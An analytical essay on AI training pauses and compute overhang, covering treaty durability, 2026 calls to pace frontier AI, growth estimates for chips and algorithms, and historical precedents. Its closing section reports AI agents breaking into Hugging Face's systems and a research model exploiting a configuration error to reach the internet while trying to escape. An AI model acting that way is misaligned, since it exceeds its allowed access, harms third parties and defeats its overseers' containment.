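The ban on research greatly affects how long the treaty could hold. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers could build the system within the limit in about six years. At the 16-fold yearly gain that MIRI estimated for catch-up, they would need two and a half years. If the ban on research reduced the gain to 1.3 times a year, they would need about 26 years.

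Suppressing algorithms is also the part that would intrude most on people's lives. A large training run needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity, but an algorithm can fit on a page, so governments would have to decide which experiments people may run and which results they may publish. Belrose expected safety research to need official approval too, in case it improved capabilities. That requirement would slow the work the pause was meant to make time for. She also thought the least careful researchers would move to companies in countries outside the agreement, perhaps by working remotely.

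Manheim replied to doubts about treaties by arguing that they can do good without working perfectly. Countries have largely kept to bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than would have them without international agreements. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, took the nuclear case as evidence against a pause, because many countries built the weapons anyway. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. AI research is probably harder to police than cloning or refrigerants, but testing whether a new method works at scale still takes many chips, which inspectors can look for.

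These restrictions would not hold forever. Alexander guessed that a total stop could buy "a few decades". An online forecasting tool gave him 2040 as the date of the singularity, and he could push it back to 2070 only by choosing settings that gave everyone very little compute. As laptops and training methods improved, regulators would have to ban ever weaker machines. Manheim was more cautious and came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. MIRI's team thought its agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI could undermine it and that the political will didn't yet exist. These are all judgements, but even if the most optimistic is right, a treaty could not delay AI indefinitely, so it would have to end in something else, such as a solution to alignment.

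### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories said the world "lacks" the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted industry and governments to have "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, the letter doesn't call for a pause. It is one of the preparations for a late slowdown, and it creates no overhang because it doesn't restrain anyone yet.

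State lawmakers went further in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing, and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. Because the letter sets no end date, the slowdown could last a few months or many years, and the amount of unused capability at the end would vary just as widely.

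Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. His reasoning is almost identical to the case for a late slowdown. He wrote that the pause people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

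He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, so hardware needn't sit idle, but they might still hold back progress that a competitor could quickly make if coordination failed.

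Amodei gave proliferation considerable attention. He backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised copying of models through their outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not mention overhang, and his September argument for extra time rests on what researchers could learn from current models. That argument would be stronger if he explained how the slowdown should end, since a year of alignment work might lose much of its value if a sudden jump in capability followed.

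By November, Amodei had also proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI could improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted companies to be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain, and Larsen and Dean made a rough estimate for their own plan to move compute away from research.

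| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

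The figures for the first three measures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland thought the figure for the six-week delay was slightly too low. He also generously assumed that the longer waiting period would apply to every small improvement. Even so, only the compute cap comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for, and Larsen and Dean thought a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They wanted governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, and named MIRI's draft agreement as one candidate.

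Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter, so he thought the United States needed an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then go as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei was confident that companies could make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it.

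The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause of a couple of years by the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* presents the pause as compatible with rapid growth, because existing models could drive years of innovation if companies built more data centres to run them. Those data centres would make a pause easier for companies and their customers to accept, but they would also be available for training as soon as it ended, unless the agreement limited how quickly developers could switch them over.

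## How much unused capability a pause would build up

Published growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much unused capability a pause would build up, although some of those rates might not hold during the pause.

### A five-year halt

Suppose that governments forbid any training run larger than the largest so far, keep the rule for five years and then drop it all at once. Without such a rule, training compute for frontier language models grows about 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Algorithmic efficiency grows about 3 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put it at 2.8 times between 2012 and 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3 times, based on the cost of running models. Together these rates multiply effective compute by 15 every year, so a stored gain converts into time as

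years of normal progress = log(gain) ÷ log(15)

During a pause, hardware can keep growing because each dollar buys more computing power and because companies spend more on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows faster, because spending on chips also rises each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

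| What continues during the halt | Gain after five years | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | 7 times | 0.7 |
| Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve | 1,800 times | 2.8 |
| The chip stock grows | 98 times | 1.7 |
| The chip stock grows and algorithms improve | 24,000 times | 3.7 |

The gains are in effective compute. The rows on cheaper chips are based on an unchanged developer budget, and the rows on the chip stock are based on the developer still controlling the same share of the world's chips. The largest reserve is worth 3.7 years. It would be worth 4.1 years if training compute would normally have grown fourfold a year, or 3.5 years if sixfold, which are the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

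Older estimates of chip stock growth give larger reserves. Steve Newman wrote on Second Thoughts in May 2026 that installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, which agrees with an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the stock alone would grow about 380-fold in five years, equivalent to 2.2 years of normal progress. With better algorithms, the gain would be about 92,000-fold, or 4.2 years. Newman also wrote that capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Steady doubling every seven months would have given only about 170-fold growth by May 2026, but growth has slowed since 2023, when sales were growing about sixfold a year.

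Even the largest reserve equals less than five years of normal progress, the length of the halt, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the chip stock. To do this, they have used a rising share of the stock or run for longer, which can't continue forever. If growth in training compute would have slowed to 2.5 times a year anyway, normal progress would be only 7.5 times a year, and a halt that didn't slow chip buying or algorithmic progress would build up the full five years of progress. After the halt, developers could in principle return to exactly where they would have been without it.

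Only a ban on all new frontier models would leave all of these gains unused until the pause ends. If the rule only caps the size of training runs, developers use better algorithms as they find them, and the sudden gain at the end is 7-fold or 98-fold rather than 1,800-fold or 24,000-fold.

Developers also couldn't use every reserve equally quickly. If chips got cheaper but nobody bought them, a developer would have to order them and build a data centre to house them, which Epoch AI says takes about two years at gigawatt scale. Chips that companies had bought during the pause to serve customers would already have power, cooling and a building, so developers could switch them to training much sooner.

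### If the largest customer stopped buying

Chip makers would not necessarily lose customers if larger training runs were halted. AI companies would still need chips to run their existing models, and demand for those models exceeds what the companies can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand, such as the amount of text that Google's systems process, grow about 10-fold. Demand would probably grow more slowly if models stopped improving, but it seems unlikely to disappear. If a halt covered only training, the chip stock would therefore probably keep growing.

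A stricter pause might also stop AI companies from buying chips, which would set back some parts of chip making more than others. An AI chip needs a processor from the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging step that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's HBM and of this packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. The pause would therefore remove nearly all demand for HBM and this type of packaging, while phone and laptop buyers would still pay for better processors.

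That protection is getting weaker. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, now devotes just under 60% of its 3-nanometre output to AI, and analysts cited by The Decoder expect 86% in 2027. The earlier 12% figure isn't directly comparable, because it also covers 4- and 5-nanometre lines and counts only four chip designers, but AI is clearly displacing other customers. This is also happening in ordinary memory. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use a majority of all DRAM manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Stopping AI purchases in 2028 would therefore damage chip progress more than stopping them in 2025 would have.

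Other customers could still pay for some progress. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that for over a decade Apple was the only company able to fund TSMC's newest production lines in advance, and that Nvidia only recently became the second. TSMC's managers put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to Futurum Group's *TSMC Q4 FY 2025 Results and FY 2026 Outlook Signal AI-Led Growth*. If chip progress returned to the rate Belrose cited for 2006 to 2021, a doubling every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computing after five years instead of 7 times. Even that rate might be too optimistic, because new production lines have become more expensive. TSMC spent $98 billion between 2019 and 2022, more than in the previous 14 years combined.

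Chip prices could fall quickly if AI companies stopped buying. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 40% as much performance as a dollar Google spent on its own TPU v6e. This is partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Nvidia would have to give up some of that margin if it lost its best customers. Memory has become expensive for a similar reason. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although shipments had risen only about 4%. Howell (2026) raises the possibility in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the current shortage will turn into overcapacity. A pause on chip purchases could cause that, and chips would become cheaper for a while even without technical progress.

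None of these price changes affects the total much, because a factor of two equals only about a quarter of a year of normal progress. They matter more for a short pause, since chips improve in spurts. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A one-year pause during the slow period would have built up almost no unused capability from cheaper chips.

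The amount of unused capability depends much more on whether companies keep buying chips than on whether chips keep improving. If purchases stopped for five years, the stock of chips would shrink as old ones wore out, and the 98-fold gain would disappear. MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't have this effect, because it requires chips to be inspected but doesn't ban making them.

### If training runs stopped growing

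At the usual rate, algorithms become 243 times as efficient in five years, which equals two years of normal progress. But researchers measured that rate while training runs were growing enormously, and the rate may depend on that growth.

Ho and colleagues inferred their rate statistically from about 230 language models and found a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally where such a gain could have come from. They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way to mark the position of each word. They measured how much more compute the weakened model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor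 of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the previous standard design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, such as better training data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to about 10²² operations, the compute that notable models used in 2023, the switch to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient. Developers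 gained another factor of 3.7 by changing how they divided compute between larger models and more data, which also helps mainly at scale. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from one invention whose benefit grew as people ran it on more hardware. For someone who used only 10¹⁶ operations over a whole decade, algorithms improved about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than hardware. At that rate, algorithms would improve 4.5-fold during a five-year pause instead of 243-fold. The reserve would fall from 1,800-fold to about 33-fold if chips got cheaper, and from 24,000-fold to about 440-fold if the chip stock grew. These smaller reserves equal 1.3 and 2.2 years of normal progress, respectively.

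That is probably too low for a halt at the frontier, though. A rule that froze the largest runs at today's size would leave researchers with vastly more than 10¹⁶ operations, so a new design that works best at scale would show most of its benefit immediately. Gundlach and colleagues' results do suggest that progress during a halt would be uneven. The switch to transformers makes up 72% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. In five years researchers might find another design of that importance, or only refinements worth a few percent each.

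Researchers might also overlook a good design because they couldn't test it in a large enough run. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale. Something similar happened when researchers worked out how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended relatively large models and little data, partly because their experiments were too small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022. Pachocki has also said that algorithmic progress follows access to compute.

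There is also good evidence that developers can make progress without larger training runs, some of it from the same experiments. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in models tens of thousands of times smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Researchers can therefore discover some scale-dependent gains with little compute if they compare how designs improve across several small sizes instead of testing at one size. Refinements that work equally well at every size are even easier to find, even if each adds little. The study also stops in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to using 10 times more compute in initial training, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Neither reasoning training nor the software changes that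 nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 required a larger initial training run.

The extrapolation is shaky because it starts from tiny models, and small errors in the trend grow large by 10²² operations. Nobody has put much effort into tuning LSTMs at scale, so the transformer's lead may look bigger than it is. Gundlach and colleagues' total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues'.

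Whether algorithmic research slows will depend partly on chips. If the chip stock grew 98-fold while the largest permitted run stayed the same, a developer that once had enough chips for one run of that size would have enough for 98. It could test many more ideas close to the frontier, and AI systems could do some of the work. Researchers would be unable only to see how those ideas behave in still larger runs. If AI companies had stopped buying chips, they would not have this extra capacity, and research would probably slow as well. The extreme outcomes, in which hardware and algorithms both keep growing or both slow down, are therefore more likely than they would be if the two were independent.

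### The shortage of 2026

Few AI chips can be idle at present. Newman reported in May that AI companies were tightening usage limits and that rental prices for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips had begun to rise sharply after falling. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Anthropic added $6 billion of annual revenue in February alone and would have added more with more compute. New factories will take time, and analysts cited by Maruccia in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect supply to cover only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027.

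Epoch AI's own calculation was less dramatic. It estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text the model has to process first, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. By these estimates, the shortage was serious mainly for coding agents, which process a lot of text. Demand has presumably grown a lot since then.

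Little hardware is unused, then, but developers could still take chips away from customers for a larger training run. The world's largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run used 40% of that capacity for 90 days, it would perform

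1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations

This is about nine times the compute behind Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, so there may have been larger runs since. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. A single data centre could therefore provide somewhere between one and nine times the compute of the largest run so far. The leading companies could also rent more elsewhere, since Epoch AI finds that they don't use much of the world's AI compute.

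The shortage somewhat supports OpenAI's 2023 argument for starting early, but only if AGI can arrive before the new chips do, and hurrying increases the supply of those chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more.

The current shortage of AI would make the reserve of computing power grow quickly during a pause. Customers who can't get enough AI now would take any chips that training no longer needed, so chip makers would have no reason to slow down. The capacity to run models might grow even faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power. After a pause, developers could therefore have enough capacity to run a very large number of copies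 of the next model they trained.

On the other hand, the compute shortage makes this a relatively good time to begin a pause. Hardware growth multiplies any existing reserve, so 98-fold growth leaves developers with a 98-fold reserve if they start with no spare compute, and about an 880-fold reserve if they start with a ninefold one. Someone who worries about overhang and thinks a pause will eventually be necessary should therefore prefer to start it while developers are short of compute. A small overhang today supports moving quickly only if the alternative is a pause that lets hardware accumulate.

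A pause in the 2030s might build up less unused capability. So far AI companies have expanded partly by taking over factories that used to make chips for other purposes. Newman reports the conventional view that by 2030 AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip production, after which the stock of AI chips can't keep growing at its current rate. If the stock grew by a factor of only 1.49 a year, it would grow sevenfold during a five-year halt to training, instead of 98-fold.

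## Whether capability would jump when a pause ends

A backlog of chips and methods makes a jump possible, but developers might use the backlog slowly or never get to use all of it. In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In the first, developers quickly return to the curve that progress would have followed without the pause, so a five-year pause soon makes no difference to how capable AI is. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the same pause delays all later progress by five years. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where. A leading company that pauses alone would regain its lead in the first model and lose it in the second.

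The first model is right if capability depends mostly on things that keep improving during a pause. Stein-Perlman suggests asking how good a language model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and developers could skip several years of gradual progress once they had enough chips. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the years in between to learn how to use that much compute.

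The second model is right if progress depends on earlier progress. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and help with research. A pause would interrupt this, although companies that can still sell their existing models would keep some of the benefits. Stein-Perlman concluded that a full return to the old curve is less realistic than it first appears.

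Even if developers can catch up, capability would jump only if the rule ended suddenly or someone evaded it, however large the backlog. A law might expire on a set date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because a rival country seemed to be getting ahead.

### Precedents in other technologies

If technologies usually return to their old curve after an interruption, there should be examples in history. Jeffrey Heninger looked for some in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, most of which tracked a technology's cost and production, and from 21 case studies of record performance. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something external, such as a war or a law, had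 caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept improving engines and developed jets for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the pre-war trend. Few people spent much money on the record, and Heninger thought someone might have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had been more important. AI companies would presumably not wait five years to use better chips.

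The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, but the technology itself caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also improved slowly as each design reached its limits and quickly when physicists found a new one. These cases are closer to Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which the hardware is ready before a necessary insight is found, than to a ban.

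Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, looks like a more promising example. American industry became more efficient during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so distillers could have restarted with better methods. Heninger couldn't find comparable costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper. But the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less money to spend on drink.

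His last example is nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the United States in the 1960s until stricter safety rules made them more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, to roughly what they were in the 1960s. If the old trend had continued unseen, loosening the rules now would make reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. But the trend is based on only four years of data, and the price of steel and concrete alone would have ended it long ago. One reader replied that engineers have designed several better generations of reactor that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, followed by some catch-up.

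Heninger knew of no good examples of overhang. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all. He still considered overhang plausible enough to worry about, but not the default outcome.

Although the study includes several hundred graphs, it provides little evidence about what happens after a pause. Testing this requires a technology that some outside force stopped, whose inputs kept improving, and which people were then free to resume. The land speed record clearly meets these conditions, and it did partly catch up. Prohibition may meet them, but there is no cost data. Nuclear power does not, because the rules on it are still in force. The study therefore shows mainly that such pauses are rare.

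AI may also depend on its main input more directly than the other technologies did. A car builder who gets a jet engine has to design a new car around it, while an AI developer who gets more chips can train a larger model in much the same way as before. Another reader pointed out that new hardware has often let deep-learning researchers quickly beat the best previous results by trying algorithms they couldn't run before. But a pause that stopped AI companies from buying chips would also slow chip progress. The pause in building record-breaking cars made no difference to jet engine makers, because those cars are such a tiny part of their market.

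A third reader offered warships as a precedent. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, but aircraft kept improving, and after the treaties lapsed the United States built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. The reader counted a small escort carrier as three tenths of a large one and calculated that the fleet was more than eight times as large in 1945 as at the start of the war. Heninger then looked at total tonnage and found that the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, may have caught up, but no other great power's did. He also learned that the data contained errors as large as a factor of ten.

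The main problem with this example is that the United States built the carriers to fight a war. Another participant in the discussion argued that it wouldn't have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war, so the buildup was probably not a return to an earlier trend. The example does suggest another danger, which is that if a war or an arms race ended an AI pause, governments might spend much more on AI than companies had before.

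### How bans end

Heninger's first explanation for the lack of precedents is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The people who won the ban are usually still active when it is about to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban does end, stricter rules often replace it. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists agreed on strict guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. They have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

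*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite. The first group includes the moratorium on recombinant DNA research and a 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The second includes bans on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made permanent in 1963. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. The essay estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

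An AI pause in particular might last for two reasons. Nobody can currently prove that an advanced AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety might have to keep extending the pause. The backlog also grows with time, and if governments can see that ending the pause would cause a sudden jump, they may end it very slowly or not at all. That caution could prevent the jump, but only if governments control when the pause ends.

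Governments might not keep to the agreement, because any country that broke it could become extremely rich. The same essay compares this to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the rewards are much smaller. Evasion would also get easier as computing got cheaper. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, progress at that rate would return them to their original price in about seven to ten years. A secret project could use only the part of the backlog that it managed to hide, but if a major power openly left the agreement, the others would probably leave too. Japan openly left the naval treaties after Britain had exploited a loophole and Italy had lied about the weight of its ships.

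Heninger also thinks that even a temporary ban would dispel the hype that new technologies depend on. Investors would move their money elsewhere and researchers would change careers. The investors might return quickly when the ban ended, but the researchers would not. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is today, because AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models they have already trained. They could probably keep most of their researchers through a short halt to training, but might find it harder over ten years.

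### The AI boom since 2022

The current boom may be a better precedent than any of Heninger's. Steve Newman argues on Second Thoughts that when ChatGPT appeared, the world already had most of what AI needed to grow. Chip factories could switch to making AI processors, developers could train models on vast amounts of digital text, and people were doing most office work on computers, where AI could take it over. He expects this reserve to run out over the next few years.

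The boom shows that a backlog can support very fast growth. But the thousandfold increase in computing capacity that Newman reports took more than four years, an average of about fivefold a year. Companies had to order chips, wait for factories to make them and build data centres. The boom also didn't follow a ban, and nobody had a large cluster ready when ChatGPT came out.

It is therefore a good guide to a pause in which AI companies also stop buying chips, since they would have to go through the same process afterwards. In a pause that stops only training, companies would finish most of this slow work before the pause ended, so it is a poor guide to that case.

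### How quickly developers could use a backlog

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to expand computing capacity at different scales.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
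| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it says the effect could be smaller. Companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days.

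Cost also slows the growth of AI clusters. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion worth of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times as large might cost $10 trillion. Epoch AI doubts that investors would risk this much at once. It expects them to fund roughly a tenfold increase and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next.

These limits would make a jump unlikely if developers had to buy the hardware after the pause, but they matter much less if the chips are already being used to serve customers. However, clusters built for that purpose may lack the fast connections that a very large training run needs.

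Developers would still have a technical reason to increase training compute in steps. Epoch AI notes that it is useful to learn how a method scales before starting a much larger run, and Stein-Perlman doubts for the same reason that a developer could skip straight to 10²⁸ operations. But a developer afraid of losing a race might skip some steps anyway.

### When a pause loses useful time

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that a pause reduces the time people have with advanced models only if developers use up the backlog faster than takeoff would have gone without the pause. People who worry about overhang usually expect takeoff to last a couple of years at most, so developers would have to use up the backlog within months, or perhaps a year. The post argues that this is unlikely, because a pause would slow investment in everything that AI progress needs and because much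 of the remaining work has to be done in sequence.

As a rough illustration, suppose that takeoff would last 24 months without a pause. If effective compute keeps growing at its normal rate of 15 times a year, it rises 225-fold over those two years. A five-year ban on new frontier models could build up a larger backlog than that, even if developers gained only from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If the pause starts just before takeoff would have begun, the backlog could therefore be enough for the entire takeoff. How long takeoff then lasts depends on how much developers increase effective compute at each step. If they increase it by at most tenfold at a time, they need three steps.

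Because the pause also adds 60 months before takeoff, the earlier formula for net harm gives the values in the last column.

| How developers use the backlog | Length of takeoff | Takeoff time lost | Value of a takeoff month above which the pause does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 4 months | 4 months | 20 months | 3 earlier months |
| Three steps of 4 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 earlier months |
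| Three steps of 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 10 earlier months |
| Three steps of 8 months | 24 months | None | No value is high enough |

Even modest delays between steps greatly affect how much the pause shortens takeoff. The pause doesn't shorten takeoff if each step takes eight months, but it halves takeoff if each step takes four. In the second case, someone who values a month of takeoff as much as ten earlier months should oppose the pause.

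A pause can't shorten takeoff by more than its full length. A five-year pause before a two-year takeoff can therefore do net harm only if a month of takeoff is worth more than two and a half earlier months, however fast developers are. This limit makes no difference for short pauses. At the same rates, a six-month ban on new models builds up about four and a half months of normal progress if the chip stock and algorithms both keep improving. The ban would do net harm if developers could use all of that progress at once during takeoff and a month of takeoff were worth more than about 1.3 earlier months. But using it all at once would be hard, since even one training run can take months.

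The table understates one risk of long pauses because it ignores what happens after AI becomes dangerous. In the previous section, the largest reserve after five years was 24,000-fold, about a hundred times more than this takeoff requires. A developer that used it all in one step could train a model far beyond the dangerous level before anyone had studied one near that level.

The table is also unfair to pauses because it is based on the assumption that danger begins only at the end of takeoff. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* compares gaining one point of capability in each of ten periods with gaining all ten points in the last period. The gradual path looks safer if danger begins at ten points. But if danger begins at two points, gradual progress reaches it in the second period, while the pause delays it until the tenth.

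Automated AI research could make the steps shorter. Suppose an eight-month step consists of four months of preparation and four of training. If AI does the preparation four times as fast, each step takes five months, and takeoff lasts 15 months instead of 24. Even if preparation took no time, three training runs would still take a year, unless developers used some of their extra chips to finish each run sooner.

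OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in more than half the cases. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures might suggest, partly because compute also limits research and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear.

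Automated research is more worrying after a pause. Without a pause, automated researchers might soon run short of chips for their experiments, but after chips had accumulated for five years, they would have plenty. None of the technologies in Heninger's study could do its own research, which is a good reason not to rely too much on his precedents. But automated research would also make takeoff faster without a pause. If takeoff would have lasted six months anyway, a pause could shorten it by at most six months.

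Automation might shorten construction as well. Epoch AI mentions robots that help build data centres and AI systems that design them, but calls these ideas very speculative.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice, first in July 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a larger run remained on hold until 28 August.

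The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had cut off internet access and repaired weaknesses that its agents had found while trying to escape, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

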